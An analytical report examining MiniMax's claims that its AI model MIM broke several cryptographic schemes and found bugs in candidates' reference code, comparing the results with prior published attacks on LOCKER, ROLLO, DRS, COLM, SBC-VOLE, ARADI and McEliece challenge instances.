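For LOCKER, MiniMax reports that MIM shrank the matrix from 42 petabytes to 58 megabytes, a factor of about 700 million. According to 高, the number of columns fell from 572 million to 2,240.

A square matrix with 572 million columns and one bit in each cell takes up about 41 petabytes, which is consistent with the larger figures. A square matrix with 2,240 columns of single bits would need only 0.6 megabytes, far less than the 58 megabytes given. The reduced matrix must have far more rows than columns or larger numbers in its cells, or the 58 megabytes must include other working memory.

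The column count also agrees with the reported speed. Solving a square linear system with N columns by ordinary elimination takes roughly N^3 steps. That is about 10^10 steps for 2,240 columns, which an ordinary processor can do in a few seconds or less, and about 2 × 10^26 steps for 572 million columns.

高 describes two sources of savings. The first is a symmetry in the equations, which allows the solver to derive several solutions from one it has already computed. Designers of compact schemes often introduce this kind of regularity deliberately so that they can store a small part of the key and generate the rest. Second, before building the matrix, MIM eliminated variables it didn't need. This greatly reduces the size of the matrix when its columns are products of variables. In the example above, going from 100 variables to 20 reduces the number of five-way products from 75 million to 15,504.

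The factor of 700 million compares the memory, not the speed, of two ways of setting up the same problem. 高 describes the one that needs more memory only as the conventional method, and neither account says that the best published attack would have needed 42 petabytes.

MiniMax says the finished attack takes 2 seconds for LOCKER across all its parameter sets. 高 gives 1.15 seconds on 12 processor threads for the LOCKER-I parameter set. Attacking ROLLO-I-128 took 5.97 seconds on one core and less than 2 megabytes of memory.

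MIM computed an equivalent private key for ROLLO-I-128. On LOCKER, it recovered only the shared secret for one conversation, but this took just 2 seconds, so an attacker could do the same to about 43,000 conversations a day.

A 4 GHz core that handles 256 bits per cycle would perform about 2^42 or 2^43 bit operations in 6 seconds, the time given for the ROLLO-I-128 attack. That is a few hundred million times fewer than the 2020 estimate of 2^71. Published estimates of this kind can be pessimistic, because they are meant to be defensible rather than to reflect the best possible program. Even so, the gap is very large for a problem that specialists had recently studied in detail. Of the four results, this one would benefit most from expert review, to establish how much of the method is new.

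高 reports that MIM applied the same approach to 27 configurations and beat the best published results on 14. Existing attacks were presumably at least as good on the other 13.

Earlier AI models had broken LOCKER and LAKE, which became ROLLO-I, but Fluri and colleagues traced both successes to bugs in the reference code.

### How often candidates fail

Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed ChaCha and helped design Classic McEliece, calculated in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023) that 48% of the 69 first-round post-quantum submissions to NIST had been broken by then. He counts a submission as broken if known attacks on its smallest version take less work than breaking AES with a 128-bit key.

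Many of these failed almost immediately, so the overall figure overstates the risk for a scheme that had already survived some scrutiny. Bernstein therefore also looked at the 48 submissions that nobody had broken by the end of the first round in 2019. A quarter of them had been broken by 2023, without any help from AI.

Surprisingly, the failure rate was higher, at 36%, for the 28 submissions that NIST chose for the second round. One likely reason is that cryptanalysts concentrate on the schemes still in the competition. Another is that contests reward small keys and high speed, which designers often achieve with a smaller security margin or by relying on a newer problem. ROLLO illustrates both reasons. It had very small keys and relied on a problem that few people had attacked with algebra, and people found weaknesses in it when they studied it more closely in the second round.

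Bernstein's definition of broken includes theoretical attacks, and practical ones are less common. In CryptanalysisBench, 18 of the 63 post-quantum schemes are in the tier for known practical attacks, and three more have practical attacks that were too slow for that tier. That makes 21 schemes, compared with the 33 broken submissions that Bernstein's percentage corresponds to. The two lists don't cover exactly the same schemes, but the difference suggests that around a dozen post-quantum candidates, like ROLLO-I, were broken only in theory.

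Hash functions have a similar history. Of the 50 SHA-3 entries in the benchmark, 11 are in the tier for known practical attacks, and a twelfth, SHAMATA, has a slower practical attack. Waterfall and Blender would bring the total to 14.

It is therefore not very surprising that practical attacks on Waterfall-256, Blender-256 and ROLLO-I exist. Cryptographers knew that all three were weak, and a scheme with an unfinished attack is about the best target for a model looking for something to break. LOCKER has no estimate in the table above, but it relies on the same decoding problem. MIM adds the last and largest part of the reduction, from around 2^70 steps to a few seconds, which no human or AI model had published for any of the four schemes.

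None of the four schemes got past the second round of its contest, so the attacks may have been missed because few researchers looked for them. That explanation would be much less plausible for a practical attack on the full version of a SHA-3 finalist such as Skein or BLAKE, because many of the world's hash-function specialists tried to break those designs during the contest's three rounds.

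## Programming errors found in the candidates' reference code

MIM also found bugs in the programs that designers had submitted with their schemes. MiniMax counts more than a dozen that nobody had reported before, all in Tier 2 reference code. It names ten affected schemes, six from the post-quantum contest and four from the lightweight one.

| Scheme | Left its contest | Mistake | Effect MiniMax reports |
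|---|---|---|---|
| DRS | January 2019 | Wrong operator in the signature check | Forged signatures in 0.1 to 0.8 seconds |
| RQC-128 | July 2020 | Leak in the sampling of random values | Plaintexts recovered in 0.41 seconds |
| LAC-128 | July 2020 | Uninitialised memory used when decryption fails | Chosen-ciphertext security broken |
| KCL | January 2019 | Seed cut short | Weakened security |
| LEDAkem | July 2020, after a merger | Wrong parameters | Weakened security |
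| QC-MDPC KEM | January 2019 | Skipped rounds, corrupted sampling or out-of-bounds memory access | None given |
| Shamash, REMUS-N1 | August 2019 | As for QC-MDPC KEM | None given |
| ForkAE | March 2021 | As for QC-MDPC KEM | None given |
| ISAP | February 2023, as a finalist | As for QC-MDPC KEM | None given |

高 calls the bugs fatal, which fits DRS and RQC-128. For most of the others, MiniMax's announcement describes a mistake but no completed attack.

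### One missing character in DRS

DRS is a lattice-based signature scheme. Its official program for checking signatures contains a typo, a single "&" where the programmer meant "&&". Both are valid in C and mean "and", but they do different things.

In C, the operator `&&` is *logical AND*. It gives true if both inputs are true, and C treats every number except zero as true. The operator `&` is *bitwise AND*, which compares two numbers in binary, digit by digit, and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1.

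In C, logical AND and bitwise AND give different results for the numbers 2 and 1. Logical AND gives true because neither number is zero. Bitwise AND gives 0, which C treats as false, because the numbers are 10 and 01 in binary and have no 1 in the same position. With 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, both operators give true. They also agree whenever both inputs are results of comparisons, because a comparison in C can only give 0 or 1. A program with the wrong operator can therefore work properly most of the time.

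A reviewer could easily miss this error because cryptographic programmers often use the single "&" on purpose. The double "&&" skips the second condition when the first is false, and the difference in running time can reveal information about secret data. Checking a signature involves no secret data, so the single "&" had no such benefit in DRS.

MiniMax reports that MIM used the error to get around the checks and forge signatures for every parameter set, so choosing larger parameters wouldn't have helped. MIM needed only the public key, whereas the usual definition of a secure signature scheme also lets the attacker see genuine signatures on messages of the attacker's choice. With the official DRS program, a stranger could have forged any key holder's signature in under a second.

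Adding the missing character removes this attack, but it doesn't fix a weakness in the design of DRS. Yang Yu and Léo Ducas had already shown in 2018 that genuine DRS signatures leak information about the private key. They estimated that an attacker with 100,000 signatures could recover the key for the smallest parameter set in fewer than 2^80 steps, when the designers had promised 2^128.

### Bad randomness

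RQC is a rank-metric scheme like LOCKER and ROLLO, so anyone who can work out the sender's random errors can read the message without the private key. MiniMax says that the RQC-128 code leaked information through the way it sampled random values, and that MIM used the leak to recover plaintexts from ciphertexts in 0.41 seconds.

Unlike the attack on ROLLO-I-128, this one doesn't involve the rank decoding problem, though both finish within seconds. As with DRS, correcting the code wouldn't restore the security the designers first promised, because the algebraic attacks that Bardet and colleagues published in 2020 also apply to RQC.

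MiniMax says that the code for KCL, a key encapsulation mechanism, truncated its *seed* and that this weakened security. Programs usually collect a short random string, the seed, and stretch it into as many random-looking values as the scheme uses. The stretching adds no real randomness, so an attacker who guesses the seed can reproduce everything the program made from it. If a program used only 32 bits of a 256-bit seed, there would be 4.3 billion possibilities, and the imaginary attacker with 10^12 trials a second would get through them in about four thousandths of a second. MiniMax gives neither the remaining length of KCL's seed nor a running time, so the damage could be anywhere from total to slight.

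In 2006 a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian made a serious mistake of this type, removing code that fed randomness into Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. For nearly two years, only the process number varied between runs, and it had just 32,768 possible values. RSA itself was fine, but users had to replace every key made with the faulty version.

### A failed decryption in LAC

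The LAC-128 bug is in code that honest users almost never run. In a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the attacker sends altered ciphertexts to the receiver and observes how it responds. If the attacker can tell which ones fail to decrypt properly, each response reveals a little about the private key, and thousands of responses may be enough to reconstruct it.

A common defence is to hide whether a ciphertext was valid. If it was invalid, the program hashes it with a secret value and returns the result as if it were a normal shared key, so the attacker sees a random-looking key in both cases.

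MiniMax reports that LAC's code doesn't copy the ciphertext into place before this hash. The program instead hashes *uninitialised memory*, which it has reserved but not yet filled and which still holds whatever was there before. The returned key then depends on this leftover data rather than on the ciphertext, and MiniMax says this breaks chosen-ciphertext security. Such a break can range from recognising failures to recovering the private key, but MiniMax doesn't report recovering a key for LAC.

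Such bugs are also hard to reproduce. The contents of the leftover memory can depend on the compiler, its settings and what the program did just before, so the same attack may work on one machine and fail on another.

### Wrong constants and missing rounds

LEDAkem, a code-based scheme, had errors in its *macros*, which are named values that the compiler copies into the program wherever the name appears. A wrong macro can change a security parameter throughout the code. The program still runs, and the sender and receiver still agree on a key because both use the same wrong value.

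MiniMax lists skipped core rounds, corrupted sampling and out-of-bounds memory accesses as faults in the reference code for ISAP, Shamash, QC-MDPC KEM, REMUS-N1 and ForkAE, but doesn't say which scheme has which fault. The corrupted sampling is probably in QC-MDPC KEM, since the other four are authenticated encryption schemes, which have little need to sample random values.

Skipped rounds can be serious or harmless, depending on how many are missing and how large the safety margin was. An out-of-bounds access occurs when a program reads or writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. This may crash the program, expose other data or have no noticeable effect. Such errors are common in other software, such as web browsers, and finding them takes no cryptanalysis.

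### How they lasted so long

The oldest of this code had been public for just under nine years, so 高 is wrong to write that cryptographers around the world had publicly examined it for more than ten. Of the ten schemes, the post-quantum entries became public in December 2017 and the lightweight ones in 2019.

The code received far less than nine years of scrutiny. Shamash and REMUS were in their contest for about four months, and DRS, KCL and QC-MDPC KEM for a little over a year. Reviewers had dozens of other entries to read, and most cared about the mathematics because a weakness in the design could eliminate a rival, while a bug would only lead to a corrected file. ISAP is the most surprising name on the list because it was under review for nearly four years and reached the final.

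Ordinary testing also misses most of these mistakes. The test values in a submission are honest inputs and the outputs the program should give. They show that the program accepts a genuine signature, but not that it rejects a forged one, and they don't exercise LAC's failure branch at all. Skipped rounds and wrong constants cause a worse problem, because designers normally produce the test values by running their own code, so the bug ends up in the test values too. A programmer who follows the specification correctly will then get different outputs and may conclude that the mistake is theirs.

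Having a second program doesn't always expose a bug. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, Bernstein (2026) counts at least four announced vulnerabilities in software for Dilithium, a post-quantum signature scheme. One was in both official implementations of version 1.0, and two more were in a later implementation described as "verified". Bernstein also shows that a programmer could accidentally bring back a version of the original bug with a small change to today's software.

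AI tools have made this kind of review much easier. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) counts 104 public findings in the first three days of NGCC, a Chinese competition for new cryptographic algorithms. An AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second. Reviewers with such tools in 2017 would probably have found several of MIM's bugs while the contest was still running.

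### How much the bugs say about MIM

Finding a bug in reference code seems to be easier for AI models than breaking a design. Fluri and colleagues tested Claude models on 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The older Sonnet 4.5 broke only nine, and just over half of those breaks exploited the design rather than faulty code. Mythos 5 broke 42, about four-fifths of them through the design. MIM's list of bugs is therefore less impressive as mathematics than its collisions in Waterfall-256.

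Seeing which bugs matter takes some understanding of the scheme. In EMBLEM, for example, earlier models found a sampling routine that returned an uninitialised value and turned the public matrix into zeros. In Twister, they found a mix-up between bits and words that made the program skip parts of the message. Fluri and colleagues point out that a model has to follow the scheme's logic to exploit such faults.

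None of MiniMax's ten schemes is among the 14 that the earlier models broke at full strength in their two-hour runs. This supports the claim that the bugs were new but doesn't prove it, because Fluri and colleagues don't list the nine further schemes that Mythos 5 broke when given sixteen hours. A bug can also be reported in an old mailing-list message or fixed in a later version of the code without appearing in any paper.

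### What a bug means for a scheme

Fluri and colleagues write that such breaks "break a codebase, not the primitive", where a primitive is a basic building block such as a cipher or a signature scheme. The best example is Dilithium, whose official code had a vulnerability in version 1.0 that the designers fixed. Rejecting the scheme because of that bug would have excluded one of the contest's winners, which went on to become the US standard ML-DSA.

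Correcting the code doesn't always undo the damage. A fix to DRS works as soon as everyone who checks signatures installs it. A fix to RQC-128 protects new messages, but an eavesdropper who recorded old ciphertexts can still decrypt them. Keys made from a truncated seed stay weak until their owners replace them, as Debian's users found.

The bugs in these ten schemes' reference code are likely to affect hardly anyone. NIST chose none of the schemes, and even when a scheme does become a standard, companies generally use optimised and separately reviewed software instead of the designers' reference code. The risk is that people copy the bugs into other programs. Reference code is free, official and usually the first working version of a scheme, so students, researchers and developers of experimental libraries start from it, and its bugs can end up in programs whose users have never heard of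 the contest.

Bugs can also distort research. A program that skips rounds runs faster than the real cipher, so measurements made with it overstate the scheme's speed. Attack experiments can go wrong in the same way, which is one reason to be careful about correcting benchmark code. Fluri and colleagues left the bugs in because patching and rechecking every scheme would be too much work, and because each patched program would differ from the one that cryptographers had evaluated.

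Neither MiniMax nor 高 mentions any designer who has confirmed one of the ten schemes' bugs or published a corrected program. Bugs in code that people still maintain are handled differently. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (2026), by Chaliasos and Pham, describes a critical bug that their AI auditor found in a library for OpenVM, a system that produces mathematical proofs that a program ran correctly. The bug let a dishonest user pass off a false equation as true. People on their team confirmed that it was exploitable and reported it. It received a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and OpenVM's developers fixed it in version 1.6.0.

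Most of the ten schemes in MiniMax's release are no longer in a contest that would give their designers a reason to do the same. Outside readers can still check the DRS claim fairly easily, because the error is a single character in a public file. For ISAP and the other four schemes in its group, MiniMax gives only one shared list, which is not detailed enough to match the claims to lines of code.

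## Attacks on peer-reviewed designs: COLM, SBC-VOLE and ARADI

MiniMax also tried MIM on designs that were newer or better studied than the abandoned NIST candidates. COLM was among the winners of an international competition in 2019, SBC-VOLE appeared at a leading conference in 2025, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ARADI in 2024. MiniMax writes that MIM found forgery or key-recovery attacks on "several peer-reviewed constructions", but press accounts name only COLM and SBC-VOLE. ARADI's designers released it as a preprint, so "peer-reviewed" describes it less well.

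Peer review is weaker evidence of security than it may sound. Conference referees have a few weeks to read many papers, so they check whether the security argument looks right but rarely have time to attack the scheme themselves. Serious attacks usually come after publication, if anyone is interested enough to try.

### COLM

COLM is an authenticated encryption scheme built on AES. Elena Andreeva and seven colleagues created it in 2016 by merging two entries in CAESAR, a competition that academic cryptographers ran from 2014 to 2019. The CAESAR committee selected six schemes for three purposes, one of which was "defence in depth", for schemes that should stay secure when users make mistakes. COLM was its second choice for that purpose, after Deoxys-II.

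The most common mistake is reusing a *nonce*, a number that goes with each message and should be used only once. In AES-GCM, which protects most web traffic, an attacker who sees two messages with the same nonce can usually work out the key that protects the authentication tags. COLM's designers wanted their scheme to resist forgery even when a nonce repeats.

COLM splits a message into 128-bit blocks and encrypts each block twice with AES. Between the two encryptions, it mixes in a running value that depends on all the earlier blocks. At the end, it encrypts a checksum of the message to produce the tag.

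COLM's designers claimed 64-bit security against forgery and supported the claim with a proof. If AES is sound, an attacker should need about 2^64 blocks of data, or 295 million terabytes, for a realistic chance of forging a message. According to 凤凰网, MIM found a structural flaw in COLM, and its attack needed only two encryption queries.

Two queries can be enough to break a scheme that has the wrong structure. If a scheme encrypts each block separately and computes the tag from the XOR of all the message blocks, an attacker can swap two ciphertext blocks. This also swaps the two message blocks, which leaves their XOR and therefore the tag unchanged. The attacker then has a forgery after a single query, however strong the block cipher is. COLM prevents this attack because its encryption of a block depends on the block's position and on everything before it. Neither 凤凰网 nor Faisal explains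 how MIM got around these defences.

Four of COLM's designers had already published practical forgeries in 2017, for devices that release decrypted text before checking the tag. Those attacks rely on seeing the released text. An attack that needs only encryption queries would be much more serious, because it would contradict the designers' main claim. It would contradict that claim even if both queries used the same nonce, since the CAESAR committee treated resistance to forgery after repeated nonces as essential for COLM's category.

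If MiniMax is right, either the proof contains a mistake or the specification differs from what the designers proved. Both have happened to similar schemes. In 2015 Mridul Nandi showed that the original proof for COPA, one of COLM's two parents, was wrong for messages whose last block is incomplete, and that an attacker could forge a message with about 2^43 queries. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu needed one query to forge messages in OCB2, which was part of an international standard and whose proof had stood for 14 years.

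The press accounts omit two details that would affect how bad the attack is. The first is which of COLM's two variants MIM attacked, since only one adds extra tags in the middle of long messages. The second is whether the attacker can choose the forged message's contents. A forged ciphertext that decrypts to random bytes counts as a break, but it is less useful to a criminal than a forged payment order. COLM's designers could probably settle both points quickly, but none of the accounts includes a reply from them or from the designers of SBC-VOLE or ARADI.

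The practical damage should be small because almost nobody seems to use COLM. CAESAR had no standards agency behind it, so winning didn't guarantee adoption. NIST later standardised Ascon, another CAESAR winner. TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures web connections, doesn't include COLM.

### SBC-VOLE

SBC-VOLE is a post-quantum signature scheme. Huth and Joux presented it at the ASIACRYPT conference in *VOLE-in-the-Head Signatures from Subfield Bilinear Collisions* (2025). The scheme's security depends on the *subfield bilinear collision* (SBC) problem, which they had introduced a year earlier.

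The secret key is a pair of 128-bit strings, x and y. The public key is a pair of lists, u and v, of large numbers from a finite field, where every calculation gives a result that fits into 257 bits. The signer adds up the entries of u at the positions where x has a 1, does the same with v, and divides the first sum by the second. The string y has to give the same ratio as x, which is why the problem has "collision" in its name. Two fixed digits at the end of each string rule out trivial solutions such as x = y. There are 2^128 candidates for each string, and Huth and Joux claim 128-bit security for the scheme in their preprint of the same title.

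To sign a message, the signer proves that they know x and y without revealing them. The signer hides each secret in a straight line, with the secret as the slope and a fresh random value as the intercept. The verifier learns one point on the line, which reveals nothing about the secret because lines of every slope pass through that point.

The signer then puts the lines into the SBC equation. In general this gives a quadratic, but the squared term cancels if x and y are a true solution. An honest signer can therefore describe the result as another straight line, and the verifier checks this at the one known point. Someone who doesn't know the key gets a parabola, which meets any straight line in at most two points. A hash of the earlier steps picks the point from about 2^130 possibilities, so a cheat has about a 1 in 2^129 chance of succeeding.

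The random values come from trees. Each tree starts from short seeds and branches until it has hundreds or thousands of leaves, and the verifier has to know every leaf except one. Sending 8,191 of 8,192 leaves would take 131 kilobytes. The signer instead sends 13 inner nodes of 16 bytes each, and the verifier recomputes the leaves from these. The preprint lists six ways of choosing the number and size of the trees:

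| Trees | Leaves per tree | Signature size | Signing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 512 | 2,962 bytes | 2.41 ms |
| 13 | 1,024 | 2,786 bytes | 1.58 ms |
| 12 | 2,048 | 2,770 bytes | 1.60 ms |
| 11 | 4,096 | 2,722 bytes | 1.79 ms |
| 10 | 8,192 | 2,642 bytes | 2.21 ms |
| 9 | 32,768 | 2,674 bytes | 5.13 ms |

Designers of such schemes work hard to make signatures smaller. An RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key takes 256 bytes, about a tenth of the smallest size in the table. Signatures in Huth and Joux's previous SBC scheme took at least 3,766 bytes, so SBC-VOLE had already reduced the minimum size by about 30%.

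凤凰网 reports that MIM recovered the private key for six parameter sets and two versions of the code, and traces the problem to the mechanism that shortens signatures. The six sets may well be those in the table. Because the attack worked on two versions of the code, a chance programming error is a less likely cause, although both versions could contain the same one. The conference's archive gives the published code a "Functional" badge, which means that reviewers could run it but doesn't indicate whether the scheme is secure.

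SBC-VOLE shortens signatures in more than one way, and 凤凰网 doesn't identify which one is faulty. The signer links the trees so that they all share the same x, and leaves out values that the verifier can recompute. Huth's doctoral thesis, *The Subfield Bilinear Collision Problem and its Application to Post-Quantum Signatures* (2025), adds a technique called "MinMax commitments" to make signatures smaller still. This technique is an obvious candidate for the flaw, but no public account confirms it. If it is the source, the flaw could also affect related signature schemes, because Huth presents MinMax commitments as a general technique for them.

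*Shorter VOLE-in-the-Head-based Signatures from Vector Semi-Commitment* (Kim, Lee and Son, 2025) had already described a forgery attack on a variant of Huth and Joux's scheme. A signer must commit to the leaves before learning which one will stay hidden; otherwise a cheat could adjust them afterwards. The variant uses a single commitment instead of one for each leaf. Kim, Lee and Son last revised the paper on 15 September 2026, two months before MiniMax's release.

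It is unclear whether MIM exploited the same weakness. It reportedly recovered the private key, which is a stronger result because the attacker can then sign any message, whereas a forgery attack may have to be repeated for each one. But forgery alone defeats the purpose of a signature scheme, so MiniMax's attack is less surprising than it would have been in 2025, at least if it concerns the variant that Kim and colleagues had broken.

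Key recovery contradicts the claim of 128-bit security, but it doesn't show that the SBC problem is easy. If the flaw is in the shortening step, the designers may be able to repair the scheme by giving up some of the savings. Hardly anyone would need to replace keys, because SBC-VOLE is a research design. It came too late for NIST's current contest for additional signature schemes, which stopped accepting entries in 2023.

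### ARADI and its rounds

Patricia Greene, Mark Motley and Bryan Weeks of the NSA published ARADI, a cipher for encrypting computer memory, in August 2024. A processor reading encrypted memory has to wait for decryption, and every round makes the wait longer, so designers of such ciphers have a strong reason to use few rounds. ARADI has 16 rounds, 128-bit blocks and a 256-bit key.

The NSA has not explained why it designed ARADI as it did. Dunkelman and Ghosh point out in *Improved Key-recovery Attacks on ARADI* (2025) that outsiders can judge the cipher's security only by analyzing it themselves. Cryptographers are especially wary of unexplained choices by the NSA because the agency once promoted Dual EC, a random-number generator that most of them believe contained a back door.

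Dunkelman and Ghosh attacked 12 of the 16 rounds, two more than the best earlier attack they knew of. Their method starts from a pattern called a *zero sum*. Suppose a cipher computes an output bit from three input bits as ab ⊕ c, where ⊕ means XOR. If an attacker tries all eight inputs and XORs the results, they get 0. This always happens when the attacker varies more bits (here, three) than the formula multiplies together (here, at most two).

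More rounds make the formulas more complicated. Imagine a cipher with 128-bit blocks in which the number of bits multiplied together doubles every round. After five rounds that number is 32, and the attacker needs 2^33 chosen messages to get a zero sum, which is an afternoon's work. After six rounds it is 64, and the attacker needs 2^65 messages. After seven rounds the attack is impossible, because it would need 2^129 different messages and only 2^128 different blocks exist.

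An attacker can usually break a few more rounds by guessing part of the key, undoing the last rounds with that guess, and checking for the zero sum, which a wrong guess normally destroys. Dunkelman and Ghosh found that ARADI spreads changes from one bit to others rather slowly, so they had to guess only some of the key bits to undo the last rounds, which greatly reduced the work.

*Improved Differential Cryptanalysis of ARADI* (Mandal, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) also attacks 12 rounds, but by following differences between pairs of messages, the technique described earlier for Waterfall. The paper corrects mistakes in a previous attack to give a sound attack on 11 rounds, then adds another round. All of these attacks are theoretical.

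### Which record MIM broke

高 reports that MIM can recover the complete key of 8-round ARADI, in 2.4 seconds at best on a single core, and that researchers had previously managed at most five rounds. The five-round figure is correct only for practical attacks, since two teams had published theoretical attacks on 12 rounds in 2025. MiniMax's summary likewise describes the result as "extending the highest number of attacked rounds on a recent block cipher" without specifying practical attacks.

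高 says that MIM set new theoretical records for 9 to 12 rounds. As the published attacks already reached 12 rounds, these records must be for more efficient attacks rather than for attacks on more rounds. 高 gives no figures, so the improvement could be large or tiny. For a cipher with a 256-bit key, reducing an attack from 2^200 steps to 2^199 would set a record but make no practical difference. Researchers can test such attacks only in pieces, as Anthropic's researchers did with the attack in *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026).

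| Rounds of ARADI | Before MIM | Reported for MIM |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | Practical attacks | |
| 6 to 8 | Theoretical attacks | Practical attacks |
| 9 to 12 | Theoretical attacks | Cheaper theoretical attacks |
| 13 to 16 | One disputable theoretical attack | Nothing |

The attack in the last row is by Roberto La Scala and Sharwan Kumar Tiwari, who described it in June 2025 as the first algebraic attack on all 16 rounds. It guesses some of the unknowns and solves equations for the rest. If their estimate is right, ARADI is broken in theory and has no safety margin. Other specialists don't seem to count the attack, though. Four months later, Mandal and colleagues wrote that their 12-round attack left a margin of four rounds. Estimates for algebraic attacks, including those on AES, have often been too optimistic.

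Extending practical attacks from five rounds to eight is still a substantial result. A 4 GHz core runs fewer than 2^34 clock cycles in 2.4 seconds, so the attack on eight rounds must be very efficient. It also can't need much more than a few billion chosen messages, unless the 2.4 seconds excludes the time to collect them. 高 writes that MIM found a previously unnoticed mathematical regularity in ARADI's published parameters. That could be related to the slow spreading of changes that Dunkelman and Ghosh described, but 高 gives too little detail to tell.

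### Why eight rounds are not sixteen

None of this lets anyone read memory encrypted with ARADI. A device using the cipher runs all 16 rounds, so an attacker never sees the output of the eighth. The remaining eight rounds destroy the pattern the attack depends on. TechNode correctly describes MIM's attacks as being on reduced-round versions.

Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, writes that a publishable result differs greatly from one that breaks operational traffic, and that designers allow for breakthroughs in advance. Block ciphers have extra rounds for this reason, and an attack on more rounds reduces the safety margin.

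The margin is a rough measure because a round of one cipher may do much more than a round of another, so it is more useful as a fraction of each cipher's rounds. Leaving aside the disputed algebraic attack, theoretical attacks reach 75% of ARADI's rounds, compared with 70% for AES with a 128-bit key (AES-128). Practical attacks now reach half of ARADI's rounds and about 60% of AES-128's. The two ciphers' figures are similar, but AES has been studied intensely for more than 25 years and ARADI for only two, so attacks on ARADI probably have more room to improve.

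A cryptographer told 高 that nobody can yet say whether ARADI is completely broken, because the NSA hasn't published the criteria behind its parameters. Those criteria would help outsiders understand whether the NSA knew about the weakness MIM found and accepted it for the sake of speed, but they wouldn't change how many rounds the attacks can reach.

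## Solved public challenges and the reported speedups: McEliece and HAWK

In the last part of its release, MiniMax worked on problems set by other people. In a key-recovery challenge, an organiser generates a key pair, publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone who finds the private key can publish it, and others can check it by computing the public key from it and comparing the result with the organiser's. The check takes moments and requires no trust in MiniMax, its model or its code.

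Solved challenges avoid several of the doubts about the earlier results. MiniMax couldn't choose parameters to suit its attack, a faulty test program can't make a wrong key match somebody else's public key, and the model can't have memorised a key that nobody had published. But a recovered key doesn't show how long the computation took or what machine it ran on, so MiniMax's reported speedups need more checking than its keys.

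### The McEliece scheme and TII's challenge

Robert McEliece published his encryption scheme in 1978. The owner of a key secretly picks a list of n elements of a finite field and a polynomial of degree t. Together these define a *binary Goppa code*, which can correct t wrong bits in a block of n. The owner publishes a matrix that describes the code but hides the list and the polynomial. As in the code-based schemes described earlier, the sender encodes a message and adds errors that only the owner can correct quickly, here by flipping t random bits.

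An attacker can ignore the secret structure and repeatedly guess which positions are undamaged. This method, called *information-set decoding*, decrypts one message at a time. In a *structural attack*, the attacker instead tries to recover the list and the polynomial from the public matrix.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, announced a competition on McEliece in May 2023, with $75,000 in prizes. The number in the label of each key-recovery instance, such as TII-83, is TII's estimate of its security in bits. TII-83 was the highest-numbered instance solved by the May 2024 deadline, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a workshop talk given in August (Saarinen, 2026).

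MiniMax reports recovering 94 private keys, including 55 for instances with no published solution. 凤凰网 gives solving times of 1.80 to 5.36 seconds on a 64-core server for instances that already had a public record. 高 describes the method only in outline. MIM found a hidden mathematical property that made the system of equations up to 6.59 times smaller, then tuned the code for modern processors.

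Other researchers had been solving these instances for months. Tobias Hemmert of the BSI, Germany's information security agency, solved several that had no known solution. His method, described in *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* (2026), uses polynomials that equal zero, in an especially strong sense, at every column of a matrix describing the code. In a Goppa code, these polynomials contain information about the private key. Saarinen extended the method with help from AI models and recovered the key for TII-252 in 6 minutes and 15 seconds on a 12-core laptop. In *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes* (2026), Vedenev solved TII-173, TII-249 and TII-253, and counts the first two as previously unsolved. Whether MiniMax's 55 include those two depends on when the company checked.

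高 therefore places the challenge among the problems that people already knew how to attack, where MIM made an old method much faster. All 55 keys may still be new.

### What a 252-bit label means

TII-252 is far weaker than AES with a 256-bit key, although its 252-bit label suggests similar strength. The label is based on the number of steps in an attack nobody would use, which Saarinen describes as a naive search through every possible polynomial and every possible set of field elements. There are about 2^106.5 polynomials and 2^115.6 sets, and testing each combination takes 2^29.9 steps, for a total of 2^252.

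Instances with higher-numbered labels aren't always harder. Saarinen's program took four and a half hours to solve TII-129, on a larger machine than the laptop that solved TII-252 in six minutes.

The real scheme, Classic McEliece, uses much larger parameters:

| | TII-248 | TII-252 | Smallest Classic McEliece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block length, n | 482 | 1,008 | 3,488 |
| Flipped bits, t | 7 | 11 | 64 |
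| Share of the block that carries the message | 87% | 89% | 78% |
| Possible secret polynomials | 2^60 | 2^107 | 2^762 |
| Guesses to decrypt one message | 2^21 | 2^36 | 2^143 |

The last row assumes the simplest form of information-set decoding, which takes about two million guesses for TII-248. The Classic McEliece Team used decoding software from 2008 to decrypt a message for an instance of this size in 0.17 seconds on one core. That doesn't recover the private key, but an attacker who can decrypt messages that quickly may not need it. The best versions of the same method take about 2^150 bit operations against the smallest Classic McEliece parameters.

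The main problem is the low values of t. In his original paper, McEliece treated the huge number of possible polynomials as one of the scheme's main defences, and a small t removes most of them. Bernstein objected to the small values in 2023, the day after TII announced the challenge, writing that algebraic attacks on such sizes would be unsurprising. A few days later he added that people would wrongly take these attacks for a problem with McEliece itself. In July 2026 he posted a program on his website, cr.yp.to (2026), to break what he called "fake mceliece sizes" in the program's title.

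高 writes that the problem behind the challenge is nearly half a century old and the core of a NIST candidate, which is roughly the mistake Bernstein predicted. That is true of the McEliece scheme, but the codes that cryptographers have failed to break over those decades use much larger values of t than the challenge does.

A separate set of challenges from 2019 keeps the proportions of the real scheme. By June 2026 people had solved the 28 smallest, up to n = 1,409 and t = 26. Neither TechNode nor 凤凰网 mentions any attempt by MIM on these. Solving a larger one would be much better evidence about Classic McEliece than another 55 keys from TII's list.

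### The standing of Classic McEliece in 2026

Classic McEliece had a bad year for reasons unrelated to MiniMax. In March 2025, NIST had chosen another code-based scheme, HQC, over it, citing Classic McEliece's large public keys and limited interest in using it rather than any doubt about its security. The international standards body ISO adopted Classic McEliece in June 2026. *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem* (Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues, 2026) appeared two months later.

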